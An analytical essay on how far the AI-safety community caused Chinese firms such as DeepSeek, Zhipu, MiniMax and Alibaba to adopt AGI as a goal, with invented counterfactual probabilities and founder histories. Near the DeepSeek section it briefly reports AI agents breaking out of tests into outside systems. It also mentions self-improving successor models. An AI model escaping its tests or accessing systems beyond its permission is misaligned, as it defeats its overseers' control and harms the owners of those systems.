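A company that copied OpenAI out of rivalry, without a thought for AI risk, could still have depended on the safety community indirectly. But tracing a company's goal back to that community doesn't prove that the company needed the community to adopt it. The American telephone industry descends from Alexander Graham Bell's patent, but a lawyer for another inventor, Elisha Gray, filed papers for a similar device on the same day in February 1876. Without Bell, Americans would probably have had telephones at about the same time. Similarly, even if Alibaba took its goal from OpenAI, and OpenAI took it from the safety community, Alibaba might still have adopted the goal without that community if another laboratory had taken OpenAI's place.

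Writers on the subject often skip the question of what would have happened without the safety community, although the answer decides whether that community is to blame for the AGI race. For example, a forum commenter who blamed it, under *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, began the sentence with "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside".

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works, and nobody has measured them.

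A firm adopts AGI as a goal with probability 0.9 if some laboratory has shown the way, and with probability 0.2 if none has. In the real world OpenAI showed the way, so the probability is 0.9. Without any AI-risk founders, another laboratory would have done so by the same date with probability 0.6. The firm's probability of adopting the goal in that world is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

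The AI-risk founders therefore raised the probability by 0.9 − 0.62 = 0.28. The safety community accounts for all of that increase if none of those founders would have started their firms without it, and for less if some would have.

The result changes a great deal with the chance that another laboratory would have taken OpenAI's place.

| Chance that another laboratory shows the way by the same date | Chance that the firm adopts the goal without AI-risk founders | Increase due to AI-risk founders |
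|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 |

If q is the chance of a replacement, the increase is 0.7 × (1 − q). Someone who agrees with Hao that only OpenAI could have done it would set q near 0 and conclude that the later firms owe their goal mostly to the founders of the first ones. With q near 1, as someone might set it who thinks large language models were bound to arrive on schedule, the later firms owe those founders almost nothing. These two people could disagree about q even if they agreed on every fact about who read Bostrom and who funded DeepMind.

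The figure of 0.28 applies to a firm before anyone knows what it will do. For a firm that has in fact adopted the goal, the chance that it would not otherwise have done so is a little higher, at 0.28 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.31. (This assumes that no firm would have adopted the goal only in the world without AI-risk founders.)

Looking at more firms helps little in answering the question, because they would all have responded to the same replacement laboratory. Among eight firms with these probabilities, about seven would adopt the goal if a replacement appeared, and one or two would if none did. The average is about five, but five is unlikely in either case. That many companies followed OpenAI is evidence that a leading laboratory's example is powerful, but it is little evidence of how likely such a laboratory was to exist.

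### Whether a firm adopts the goal, and when

The phrase "by the same date" matters in this example because the founders' effect depends on the date chosen. Suppose the chance of a replacement laboratory is 0.6 by 2023 but would have risen to 0.95 by 2033, and the other numbers stay the same. By 2033 the firm would have adopted the goal with probability 0.865 even without AI-risk founders, so they raise the probability that it ever does so by only about 0.035. They may still have brought the decision forward by several years.

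Habryka and Pace's claim was about timing, since they wrote of an effect on "AI timelines". Members of the community disagree about the size of that effect. One guess is about five years, while others have assumed ten or more, and these guesses are based on judgement, not calculation. Those years would matter to people who want to solve alignment first. A commenter under Ngo's earlier post argued that AGI would have come eventually, but that an earlier arrival leaves less time for research that has to be done in sequence.

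A delay in adopting the goal might also be longer than the resulting delay in reaching AGI. In the imagined world of *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, the public first learns about language models in 2025. By the start of 2027, companies are investing billions of dollars in them, using chips three years more advanced than real developers had when they spent similar amounts. Progress then speeds up enough that this world mostly catches up with the real one. The essay says its story is not evidence, but its assumption about chips is reasonable, since computing power would have kept getting cheaper for other customers, such as gamers.

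Christiano has used similar reasoning to defend work that speeds up AI today. He argues that if developers invest more now, they will use up the easy improvements and progress will be slower later. Ngo replies that safety researchers have made this argument about one input after another, including algorithms, investment and public awareness, until there is hardly anything left that could slow progress down later. Both are discussing when AGI will arrive, which is a separate question from when companies adopt it as a goal, since a company could adopt the goal five years late and still reach AGI only one year late.

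### More than one sufficient cause

Critics of the inheritance argument can object that several causes were each enough to make a firm adopt the goal. A founder who had wanted to build human-level AI since university did not need an example to follow. For that founder's firm, the 0.2 in the calculation might be 0.8, and the AI-risk founders would have raised the probability of adoption by only 0.04.

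A supporter of the argument can reply that wanting AGI is not enough to make it a company's goal. A founder also needed a method that seemed likely to work, employees, and usually investors, and OpenAI's success had made all of these easier to find by 2023. Without OpenAI, a founder who wanted AGI just as much might have achieved nothing. This reply is weaker for a founder who could pay for the work himself.

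The objection also applies one step earlier. If OpenAI had not existed, DeepMind or Anthropic might have filled the gap, so no single laboratory seems to have been necessary. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and people who cared about AI risk helped to start all three. Ngo describes researchers who justified their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, when the most likely replacement was another group of alignment researchers with the same excuse. Without the safety community, all three laboratories might never have existed. The 0.6 in the calculation must therefore refer to laboratories without founders from the AI-risk community, such as those inside Google, Facebook and Microsoft.

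In his earlier post, Ngo calls this excuse "jumping down the slippery slope", meaning that people think an outcome is so inevitable that they see little harm in contributing to it, and so hasten it. He is criticizing how people reasoned, and the criticism could be fair even if the outcome really was inevitable.

### Parallel discovery

The other main objection is that someone else would have discovered the same things independently. Google, which invented the transformer, had its own conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021 but had not released it to the public. Even Ngo, who blames the safety community for a good deal, rejects Hao's claim that large language models could have come only from OpenAI. He thinks she underestimates the effect of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing power. As training a large model gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to try it, so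 eventually one of them will.

DeepMind's slow start with language models is some evidence on the other side, and so is the case of Facebook's AI laboratory. Yann LeCun co-founded the laboratory, and *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* gives him as an example of a laboratory founder whom the safety community never convinced. The laboratory had money and excellent researchers and owed nothing to AI-risk founders, so it was an obvious candidate to replace OpenAI. But as late as 2024, according to a comment under Ngo's earlier post, LeCun was saying that large language models "can not solve problems they haven't been trained on". A laboratory whose founder holds that view is less likely to commit all its resources to making such models larger.

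A replacement would also have had to announce AGI as its goal. If Google had released the first popular chatbot and called it a better search engine, other companies would have had no such goal to copy. Continuing the invented example, suppose a firm without AI-risk founders had a 0.8 chance of producing something like ChatGPT by the same date, and such a firm had a 0.5 chance of naming AGI as its purpose. The chance of a full replacement is then 0.4, and the increase due to AI-risk founders rises from 0.28 to 0.42. However, some people outside the safety community also wanted AGI and said so, including Zhu Song-Chun in Beijing.

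OpenAI's existence may have kept potential replacements from appearing, which would make OpenAI look more necessary than it was. Willison quotes an email, made public in Musk's lawsuit, that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022. Altman argued that releasing a model would discourage others from releasing equally powerful ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". But the email shows only what he expected, and the release of ChatGPT two months later had the opposite effect on funding.

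A company without founders from the AI-risk community would very probably have released a popular chatbot within a few years of 2022, because chips were getting cheaper and Google was working on conversational models. It is much less certain that such a company would have called AGI its purpose, or done so early enough for other firms to adopt the goal when they did.

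## DeepSeek and what its founder knew before ChatGPT

Of the later firms, DeepSeek has the best claim to have chosen AGI as a goal independently. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had studied AI at university and could pay for the work himself. In 2021, at least eleven months before ChatGPT came out, his hedge fund bought about 10,000 chips of the kind used to train large language models. The purchase is much better documented than his reasons for it.

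### From trading to supercomputers

Liang grew up in Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast, and entered Zhejiang University at 17. He took a first degree in electronics and communication engineering and finished a master's in a related subject in 2010, according to *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025). Yu, who interviewed him in 2023 and 2024, describes his subject as AI. She writes that as a student he was already convinced that AI would change the world, when few people in China thought so. Many people believe this without wanting to build AGI, so it doesn't show that he had that goal as a student.

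After university he rented a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried one field after another before succeeding in finance. He started a small investment firm in 2013. In 2015 he and several university friends founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to choose its trades. By 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion).

The fund's stock of graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, grew with it. Liang told Yu that it had started with a single card and had about 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. High-Flyer set up an AI company in 2019 and built Firefly I, a computing cluster with 1,100 chips, for about 200 million yuan. Its 2021 cluster, Firefly II, cost five times as much.

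| Date | OpenAI and the field | High-Flyer and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet wins an image-recognition contest | |
| 2015 | OpenAI starts | High-Flyer starts; about 100 chips |
| 2019 | | AI company founded; Firefly I, 1,100 chips |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | |
| 2021 | | Firefly II, about 10,000 chips |
| Late 2022 | ChatGPT | Hiring for large models begins |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | |
| April 2023 | | High-Flyer announces its AGI effort |
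| May 2023 | | High-Flyer names the new company DeepSeek |

### What the 2021 purchase shows

High-Flyer bought the chips after GPT-3 came out, and it bought more than its earlier growth would have predicted. Between 2015 and 2019 its number of chips grew tenfold, or about 78% a year. At that rate it would have had about 3,200 in 2021, and it had about three times as many. What Liang says he learned from GPT-3 would explain the jump. But by then High-Flyer was also one of the four largest quantitative funds in China, so it could afford more chips for any purpose.

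Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, repeats what one of Liang's business partners told the Financial Times, that when they first met, Liang was talking about a 10,000-chip cluster "to train his own models". The partner did not take him seriously, and recalled that Liang could explain his vision only by saying that it would change the game. This account is useful because it does not come from Liang, but the partner gave it from memory after DeepSeek had become famous, and "his own models" could have meant many kinds, including models of the stock market.

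Liang's own explanation of the cluster is closer to a general interest in machine learning than to a plan for AGI. He told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few cards and that High-Flyer had done a lot of research outside investing, but his example of that research was a search for a single framework that could describe the whole financial market, and for signs that it might apply more widely. He said he bought the cards out of curiosity about the limits of what AI could do, and added that researchers who have run a small experiment always want to run a larger one.

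He also said the fund had risked little. Old cards still sold for good prices second-hand, and electricity and maintenance cost only about 1% of the hardware's price each year. Because the fund could resell its chips, it could have bought them without a firm belief in AGI.

Liang did not mention AGI in one of his few statements from before ChatGPT, a speech at an awards ceremony that Xinmin Weekly (2025) dates to 2021. He said that the future of quantitative investing was to use technology to make markets more efficient. His audience would have expected a speech about investing, so the omission is weak evidence about what else he had in mind. A record of the programs that High-Flyer ran on Firefly II in 2021 and 2022 would be much better evidence.

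It is also possible that the chips led to the goal. By the spring of 2023, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such chips, and the United States had restricted sales of the best ones to China. High-Flyer, which had bought its chips for other reasons, now had one of the few clusters in the country that could train a large model from scratch. Liang told Yu that High-Flyer was one of the best candidates at that moment because it wanted to do this and was able to.

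### What Liang said in 2023 and 2024

The May 2023 conversation with Yu was Liang's first public interview after more than ten years in business. She asked why a hedge fund would build large models. He replied that many of High-Flyer's first employees had worked on AI and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things they could do next, "so for us it was a question of how, not why". His answer explains why AGI would attract people who enjoy hard problems, but not when it began to attract them.

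His other reason was that he wanted to test a conjecture. He suggested that language may be the essence of human intelligence, and that when people believe they are thinking, they are weaving language in their heads. If so, human-like AI could come from a language model. The idea does not depend on worry about AI risk or on what competitors were doing, but it would have been a much less natural guess before GPT-3.

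When Yu said it was crazy for a business to enter research that could absorb unlimited money, Liang agreed that he probably could not find a commercial reason for it. In the English translation, he explains that it is "not profitable". The translation is fair, though the Chinese printed by Xinmin Weekly, *huabulai* (划不来), is closer to "not worth the cost". The magazine runs this answer together with Liang's well-known comparison of the spending to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play it. In the full interview, he made that comparison about the chip cluster, so it supports curiosity as his motive for the 2021 purchase but should not be read as explaining why he chose AGI.

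By the second interview, in July 2024, DeepSeek had released its V2 model at such a low price that Alibaba, Tencent and others cut their own prices. Liang said AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. The English version in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* gives the same forecast as the earlier translation. Liang also said the company had no agreed route to AGI but was betting on mathematics and code, on models that handle more than text, and on language itself.

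He also cited the goal of AGI to explain why DeepSeek designed its own model structure. Most Chinese companies copied the structure of Meta's Llama models, which he thought reasonable for anyone who wanted to sell applications quickly. DeepSeek wanted AGI and had few chips, so it looked for structures that would use them more efficiently. Its new version of attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another, needed only 5% to 13% of the memory that the usual design did. Any company that sells AI would like to cut its costs that much, but few Chinese start-ups were then willing to fund months of research that wouldn't end in a product.

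Another of his answers supports the explanation that firms name AGI as a goal to attract staff. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says that the most talented people are most drawn to the world's toughest problems, and that this is how DeepSeek could recruit them without publicity. A small company competing with Alibaba and Tencent for graduates had good reason to say it was building AGI, whatever its founder believed, though he, unlike Zuckerberg, did not present recruitment as a reason for announcing the goal.

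### What ChatGPT changed

Liang told Yu that DeepSeek began hiring at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. He did not mention any earlier language-model team, although by then GPT-3 had been out for roughly two and a half years and High-Flyer had owned a suitable cluster for at least eleven months. High-Flyer announced its AGI effort about four and a half months after ChatGPT's release. If GPT-3 had been enough to persuade Liang to pursue AGI, he would have had strong reason to start hiring in 2021, when few others in China were looking for the same people.

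Some delay is understandable. High-Flyer lent DeepSeek some staff, who may have been studying language models before DeepSeek existed. ChatGPT also made it easier to find engineers. Even so, the timing suggests that ChatGPT's release led DeepSeek's founder to start a company around an interest he already had.

The new company's first target was also an OpenAI model, GPT-4. Liang said DeepSeek would study the model's mysteries while replicating it. He expected both large companies and start-ups to have their own language models by 2024 at the latest, because OpenAI had shown the way and the methods were in published papers and code. Following OpenAI's lead in this way is close to information-based imitation.

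Rivalry-based imitation fits DeepSeek less well. High-Flyer sold investments, so ChatGPT took no customers from it. DeepSeek gave its models away, and in 2024 Liang said he did not really care when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, matched his prices. But he did feel rivalry between countries. He told Yu that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever, and that the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation. That ambition might lead someone to choose the hardest goal available, which OpenAI and DeepMind had defined by 2023.

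Lazarus gives a more ordinary reason for the timing. She writes that High-Flyer, after losses and under pressure from regulators, turned to advanced AI to match the Chinese government's priorities. Pressure on the fund may well have made a second business attractive in 2023, but it does not explain why the company stuck to research instead of products, since research was a poor way to replace lost income.

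### The investor meeting of 2026

Liang gave both interviews after ChatGPT came out. During the first, he was recruiting and looking for funders, so he stood to gain from seeming like an early believer in AI. When Yu asked how to tell believers from speculators, he answered that believers had been there before and were likely to buy chips in bulk, as he had done. But he also volunteered that his hiring had started with ChatGPT and that he meant to replicate GPT-4. A founder inventing a history of independence would probably have left those facts out.

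Liang gave a third account to investors, which makes it possible to check how much his story changes with the audience. In 2026 DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time, raising more than 50 billion yuan in a round that closed in June. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, according to the newsletter Sinocism (2026). While the round was open, he explained the company to investors in what became known as the four-hour meeting. A transcript spread online in July, and Sinocism published a translation.

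Nobody has authenticated the transcript. The financial website Gelonghui published a full Chinese text, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, with a note that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. According to an introduction reproduced by Sinocism, a Chinese outlet compiled the text from more than three hours of conversation and edited it lightly.

Other reports support the transcript's general content. On 22 May, two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors AGI research would come before commercial products. In June, Liu's *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (2026) also described the four-hour meeting. Fan and Li's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online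 reports, although their employer, Bloomberg, had not verified the transcript. The transcript can therefore support claims about the topics Liang discussed at length, but not about his exact words.

Liang's account of DeepSeek had changed in two ways since 2023. In the transcript he said that the company began with little money and few chips, and he presented DeepSeek as ordinary people who achieved something unusual through restraint. In 2023, his 10,000 chips had been the most striking thing about the company. Both descriptions can be true, since American laboratories own far more chips, but each suited its audience. He had also told Yu that he probably could not find a commercial reason for the work, but he now told investors he had no doubt that AGI would be commercially very valuable.

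In a panel discussion reproduced in Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, DeepSeek representative Victor Chen also described the company as founded in 2023 to achieve AGI. All these accounts agree that AGI has been DeepSeek's goal since 2023, but none of them can show that Liang already wanted it in 2021.

### Contact with the safety community

Liang did not mention Bostrom, Yudkowsky or anyone else in the safety community in any statement from before DeepSeek's founding or in either interview. But he spoke in public so rarely that his silence is not strong evidence of what he had read.

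Influence through staff is easier to rule out. When Yu asked whether he would recruit from OpenAI or Facebook's AI laboratory, Liang said that experience mattered less than ability and that China had plenty of suitable people. New graduates and people one or two years out of university filled most of High-Flyer's core technical jobs. In 2024 he said that nobody on the V2 team had come back to China from abroad. Those researchers had certainly read papers from OpenAI and DeepMind, but DeepSeek had no hire comparable to Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind.

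DeepSeek's mission statement also gives no sign of the community's influence. ChinaTalk quotes it as "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity" and notes that it does not mention safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. OpenAI, by contrast, has long said its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If DeepSeek had simply copied OpenAI's goal to look respectable, it might have copied some of that language too. But a slogan is weak evidence, and in the leaked transcript Liang says the company has never written its vision down.

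The investor meeting is more informative because it was so long. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis of the leaked text, observes that the dangers of AGI "never come up", and Gelonghui's Chinese version supports this. Investors were asking about chips, prices and revenue, and a founder who wants their money has little reason to bring up catastrophe. Even so, Liang had several natural opportunities to raise the dangers. He described a future model that would keep learning as people do, then do everything people can do, and then develop its own successor. The last step is the one that most alarms the safety community, but Liang told the investors that it would make the rest of the work easier. He said the company's greatest risk was that his team might leave.

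Anthropic, by contrast, raised existential dangers with investors in the prospectus for its share offering (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). The comparison is imperfect because companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, reasons that don't apply to a private conversation.

Liang knew at least one idea that the safety community had helped to spread. In the transcript he says that "prophets" of long ago expected a singularity, a sudden point at which AI begins to improve itself, and that he expects a gradual process instead. Yudkowsky's research organisation was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, but science-fiction writers and futurists also used the word, so Liang's use of it does not show where he learned it. He was also speaking three years after he founded DeepSeek, and he used the idea to explain a research plan, without mentioning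 the warnings that often go with it.

The meeting is therefore fairly good evidence that Liang did not give fear of AGI as a reason for building it in 2026, and some evidence that he did not in 2023. He may still have known the arguments about AI risk. He could have read Bostrom years earlier and been unconvinced, or had concerns that he kept from investors.

### Warnings that came later

People at DeepSeek have since discussed the dangers in public. On 14 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek developer, wrote on the Chinese social network WeChat that humanity had never hesitated to destroy itself. He argued that if he resigned, or even sabotaged the training of a model, other companies' models would keep advancing and overwhelm him, so he had no choice but to join a brutal arms race. He said the next day that this was only his personal opinion. *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (Park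 [박], 2026) reported the post, which drew more than 100,000 views in two days.

This is the excuse Ngo criticised, that someone else would do the work anyway. It also clearly expresses rivalry as a motive. Antipov (2026), in *Гитлер с атомной бомбой. В DeepSeek так описали монополию на ИИ*, explains that Liu, who had worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models, was opposing a proposal to slow AI down, which Dario Amodei had published two days earlier. So by 2026 an AI-risk founder was shaping what at least one DeepSeek developer argued about. But Liu wrote this three years and five months after High-Flyer announced the goal, and he had no known part in choosing it.

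Liu's greatest fear was that a few American companies might control the best AI. He compared Anthropic getting AGI first to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted some exaggeration. Liang had voiced a much milder concern in 2023, when he told Yu that he wanted even small developers to have cheap access to large models, so that a few companies would not monopolise them. OpenAI's founders had once had a similar worry about Google, but Liang could easily have come to this view without them, since it is common among open-source programmers.

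DeepSeek's official statements are also recent, so they are not evidence of what Liang knew or feared when he chose the goal. Thorbecke reported in October 2026 that a new paper co-written by Liang warned that the behaviour of AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, can be "untrustworthy". On 3 December the company published a risk policy that covers loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. By then, agents from several companies had broken out of tests and into outside systems, so DeepSeek had recent events to respond to.

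### How independent DeepSeek was

Liang's own conviction explains a good deal about DeepSeek. He was interested in AI from his student days, spent heavily on it when most people around him saw no point, and founded a company that put research before revenue. But his documented interest before ChatGPT was in machine learning broadly, and nothing from that period shows that AGI was his goal. His later account makes it plausible that he already had AGI in mind, and the business partner's recollection makes it somewhat more plausible.

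OpenAI's results explain why Liang started with language models and why he did so in 2023. By his account, GPT-3 made the direction clear, the first hiring coincided with ChatGPT's release, and GPT-4 was the first model he aimed to replicate. His case is a good example of published results persuading a technically able outsider, though he founded DeepSeek only after those results had become a popular success.

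The evidence that the safety community influenced Liang's adoption of the goal is entirely indirect. No sign has emerged that he encountered its writings or its people beforehand. He did rely on OpenAI, and so on whatever part the community played in creating it. How much that matters again depends on whether another laboratory would have produced something like GPT-3. Liang seems to have thought this quite possible, since he told Yu in 2024 that ChatGPT came from OpenAI partly by historical accident.

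In the earlier invented example, a firm had a 0.2 chance of adopting the goal if no laboratory had set an example. Liang had money, chips and a long-standing interest, so his chance should be higher, perhaps 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, the AI-risk founders would have raised the probability that DeepSeek adopted the goal by 0.16 instead of 0.28. A figure much above 0.5 would be hard to defend for a date as early as 2023, because without GPT-3 Liang would have had less reason to use his chips on language models. With another ten years and cheaper chips, he would probably have tried to build AGI without OpenAI's example.

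## Chinese start-ups, Alibaba and Tencent

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek from his hedge fund and needed nobody's approval. Most other Chinese founders and executives who took up AGI had to persuade investors or shareholders, so they had more reason than Liang to repeat a goal that OpenAI had made respectable. They could also have adopted the goal because of their own research, or picked it up from people returning from American laboratories.

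### Start-ups older than ChatGPT

Zhipu and MiniMax were founded before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Moonshot AI was founded after. The founders of all three have called AGI their goal, but the earliest of these statements that can be firmly dated are from 2024 and 2025.

| Firm | Founder | Started | Earliest dated AGI statement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie | 2019 | May 2024 |
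| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | December 2021 | July 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | 2023 | February 2024 |

Zhipu came out of Tang's laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang told its history at AGI-Next, a summit that Zhipu and Tsinghua held on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) includes a translation of his talk. He said that in 2019 his group was doing well internationally in two fields that deal with networks of linked facts, but it paused its work in both and moved everyone to large models. He wanted to see whether machines could think even a little like people.

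If Tang has the year right, he turned to large models before GPT-3, but his own timeline is less clear. *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI* (Tang, 2024), his slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, labels a diagram of machine memory and reasoning "Our Plan since 2019" but places the group's first language models after GPT-3. By August 2022 the group had trained GLM-130B, a model about three-quarters the size of GPT-3. Zhipu was therefore well into large language models before ChatGPT, whatever it called the purpose of the work at the time. In 2026 Tang said that he had "happened to encounter AGI" and that it suited him because it rewards long effort. He sounds more like a professor whose research led him to the goal than a founder who started a company to reach it.

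OpenAI played a larger part in Yan Junjie's story. According to a profile by Turing Post (2026), he traces his interest to three events. As an intern at the search company Baidu in 2014, he saw speech recognition improve smoothly as engineers added data and chips. In 2019, an OpenAI system beat the best professional teams at Dota 2, a video game he played himself. Then he read OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. He left the computer-vision firm SenseTime and registered MiniMax in Shanghai in December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT was released.

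Yan says he told investors that he was working towards AGI, and that some called him a fraud. He said this years later, but the company's registration and the roughly $30 million that a venture fund invested early in 2022 are on record. According to the profile, MiniMax spent its first year or so training general-purpose models and released no products. If Yan remembers those meetings accurately, the word "AGI" hurt his credibility in 2022, so he was not using it as a fashionable label. His case for independence is better than Liang's in one respect, because he started a language-model company before ChatGPT made that look sensible, but two of the three events that persuaded him were OpenAI's work.

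The Baidu episode also bears on whether another laboratory could have taken OpenAI's place. Baidu had no founder from the AI-risk community, and its engineers noticed the benefits of scale years before OpenAI published its paper on scaling laws. Yan complains that Baidu then did nothing with the discovery. Dario Amodei worked on similar problems at Baidu at around the same time, and it was he who later pushed OpenAI to build larger language models. So a company outside the safety community found an important part of the method, and a man from inside it made the most of it elsewhere. (Yan has not always given Baidu the credit. In 2026 he told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the most important discoveries, including scaling laws, came from abroad.)

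MiniMax's account of its beginnings probably includes some later ideas. Xue (2026), a vice-president of the company, said in a talk in Shanghai that MiniMax had defined AGI "from day one" as an agent that can pass a generalised Turing test, meaning people could not tell it from a person in text, images, video or sound. Xue added that the company had foreseen five levels of progress: chat, reasoning, agents, innovation and running an organisation. OpenAI was using the same five levels, in the same order, in 2024. MiniMax may have thought of them first, but more likely someone added them to the account later.

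Xue also said that MiniMax's mission was to share the benefits of AI with everyone, not to build a superintelligent machine. Yan had similarly said in a July 2025 speech that AGI would become a reality and must "serve the many, not the few" (MiniMax, 2025). The sentiment is close to OpenAI's mission statement but leaves out its suggestion that AGI might go badly wrong.

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot after ChatGPT's release, but he had already worked on language models for years. He studied at Tsinghua under Tang, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, and interned at Google and Meta, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). He was also first author of two widely cited papers on language models. Although he trained partly in the United States, he did not work at a laboratory with AI-risk founders before returning to China.

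Yang Zhilin is unusually open about his debt to OpenAI. In an interview of 21 February 2024, introduced in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, he described Moonshot as a combination of "OpenAI's technology idealism" and ByteDance's business philosophy. He also had a technical reason for his ambition. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, he says that after 70 or 80 years of AI research, the only thing that truly works is scaling up. ChinaTalk quotes him as calling AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* reports that he looks for colleagues who believe the same. The ordinary explanations of research results, OpenAI's example and the need to recruit all apply to him.

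These founders also knew one another's work. The references in Tang's slides list Yang as a co-author of the 2021 paper that introduced the GLM models. They also list Lin Junyang, later the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, as a co-author of the paper on Tang's image generator CogView, from the same year. The method clearly spread from one firm to another through Chinese research. It is harder to establish whether the goal did too, because people can write a paper on language models together without agreeing on what the models are for.

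### Zhipu and "superalignment"

Tang has used a phrase that seems to come straight from the safety community. ChinaTalk quotes him as saying that Zhipu does AGI research "around superintelligence and superalignment". OpenAI had made the second word known in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It dissolved the team in May 2024. In the same month, Tang showed his ICLR audience a slide headed "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment", which listed "AI Security" next to the alignment item. (Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.)

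The slide is good evidence that Tang knew OpenAI's safety vocabulary by May 2024. It cannot explain why Zhipu took up large models, because the company had already been building them for about three years.

Borrowing the word also fits Zhipu's habit of following OpenAI. Tang's slides match OpenAI's products with Zhipu's: ChatGPT with ChatGLM, DALL-E with CogView, Codex with CodeGeeX and WebGPT with WebGLM, among others. A company that matches each of a rival's products may well match its research programmes too. Zhipu could copy WebGPT, for instance, whether or not it shared some OpenAI researchers' hope that WebGPT would make models more honest.

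Zhipu's leaders also have less to worry about because they use "superintelligence" in a weaker sense. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, told Reuters (2025) that it might arrive by 2030 but would probably surpass people only in some respects, and that the idea was too vague for a precise timeline. Tang gave a similar account at AGI-Next. He said that computers can already store more than people, run more complicated logic and search faster, and that together these abilities might produce a superintelligence that exceeds people "in certain areas". Sutskever and Leike's programme assumed that AI would outthink its supervisors generally, so someone who expects a more limited machine has little need for it.

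Tang did not mention superalignment in the version of that talk that ChinaTalk published, but the translators had cut the day's transcript by half, so he may have mentioned it in a passage they left out. He did welcome the idea of self-aware models, which he considered possible and worth exploring. In an internal memo in mid-2026, he told staff to put AGI ahead of short-term sales and wrote that "anything short of the summit is failure", according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. His ambition had grown, but his use of the word "superalignment" remains the main sign that he took anything from OpenAI's safety researchers.

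### Alibaba's ultimate goal

Alibaba was working on large models years before it declared the goal. Lin told the AGI-Next audience that in 2021, when he was already developing such models there, the company's chip designers asked him whether large models would still use the transformer design three years later. A new chip takes about that long to develop. He replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. The two teams didn't understand each other, and nothing came of it. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes a similar imagined world, in which companies develop language models as one engineering project among many.

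Eddie Wu said in February 2025 that Alibaba's "ultimate goal is to achieve AGI". In remarks quoted by ChinaTalk, he argued that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so a machine that could do most of what people do would create the largest industry in the world. This argument is entirely commercial and doesn't depend on the ideas of Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

He made it a few weeks after DeepSeek had become famous, which suggests that he was thinking of a Chinese rival as well as an American one. Alibaba had also been investing in companies with the same goal. ChinaTalk reports that by early 2025 it had put about $1 billion into Moonshot and, together with Tencent, $341 million into Zhipu. Alibaba may have picked up the ambition from the companies it funded, as Microsoft may have from OpenAI.

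Wu may have wanted AGI for some time before he felt politically free to say so. In 2020 Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators, and the authorities stopped the share offering of Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate. According to the writer Afra Wang, large Chinese companies then went a long time without talking about grand visions. In February 2025, a few days before Wu's statement, Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs, which many people took as a sign that the pressure was over.

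His fullest statement came on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba's annual technology conference. The complete speech is reproduced by Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, ChinaTalk's version of *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*. Wu said that AGI now looked inevitable and was only a beginning, and he described three stages on the way to superintelligence:

1. **Learning from people.** Models train on the text that people have put on the internet, and learn to converse, answer questions and reason.
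2. **Assisting people.** Models act in the world by using software and other tools. They also write their own programs, so that anyone can have one built by describing it in ordinary language.
3. **Surpassing people.** Models learn from raw data about the physical world and retrain themselves, redesigning their own structure as they go. Millions of small corrections add up to a system that keeps improving without human help.

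In the third stage, he said, a superintelligence with access to all the data about a carmaker's cars would design next year's model directly. The result would be better than a model planned from customer surveys and meetings, which provide second-hand information.

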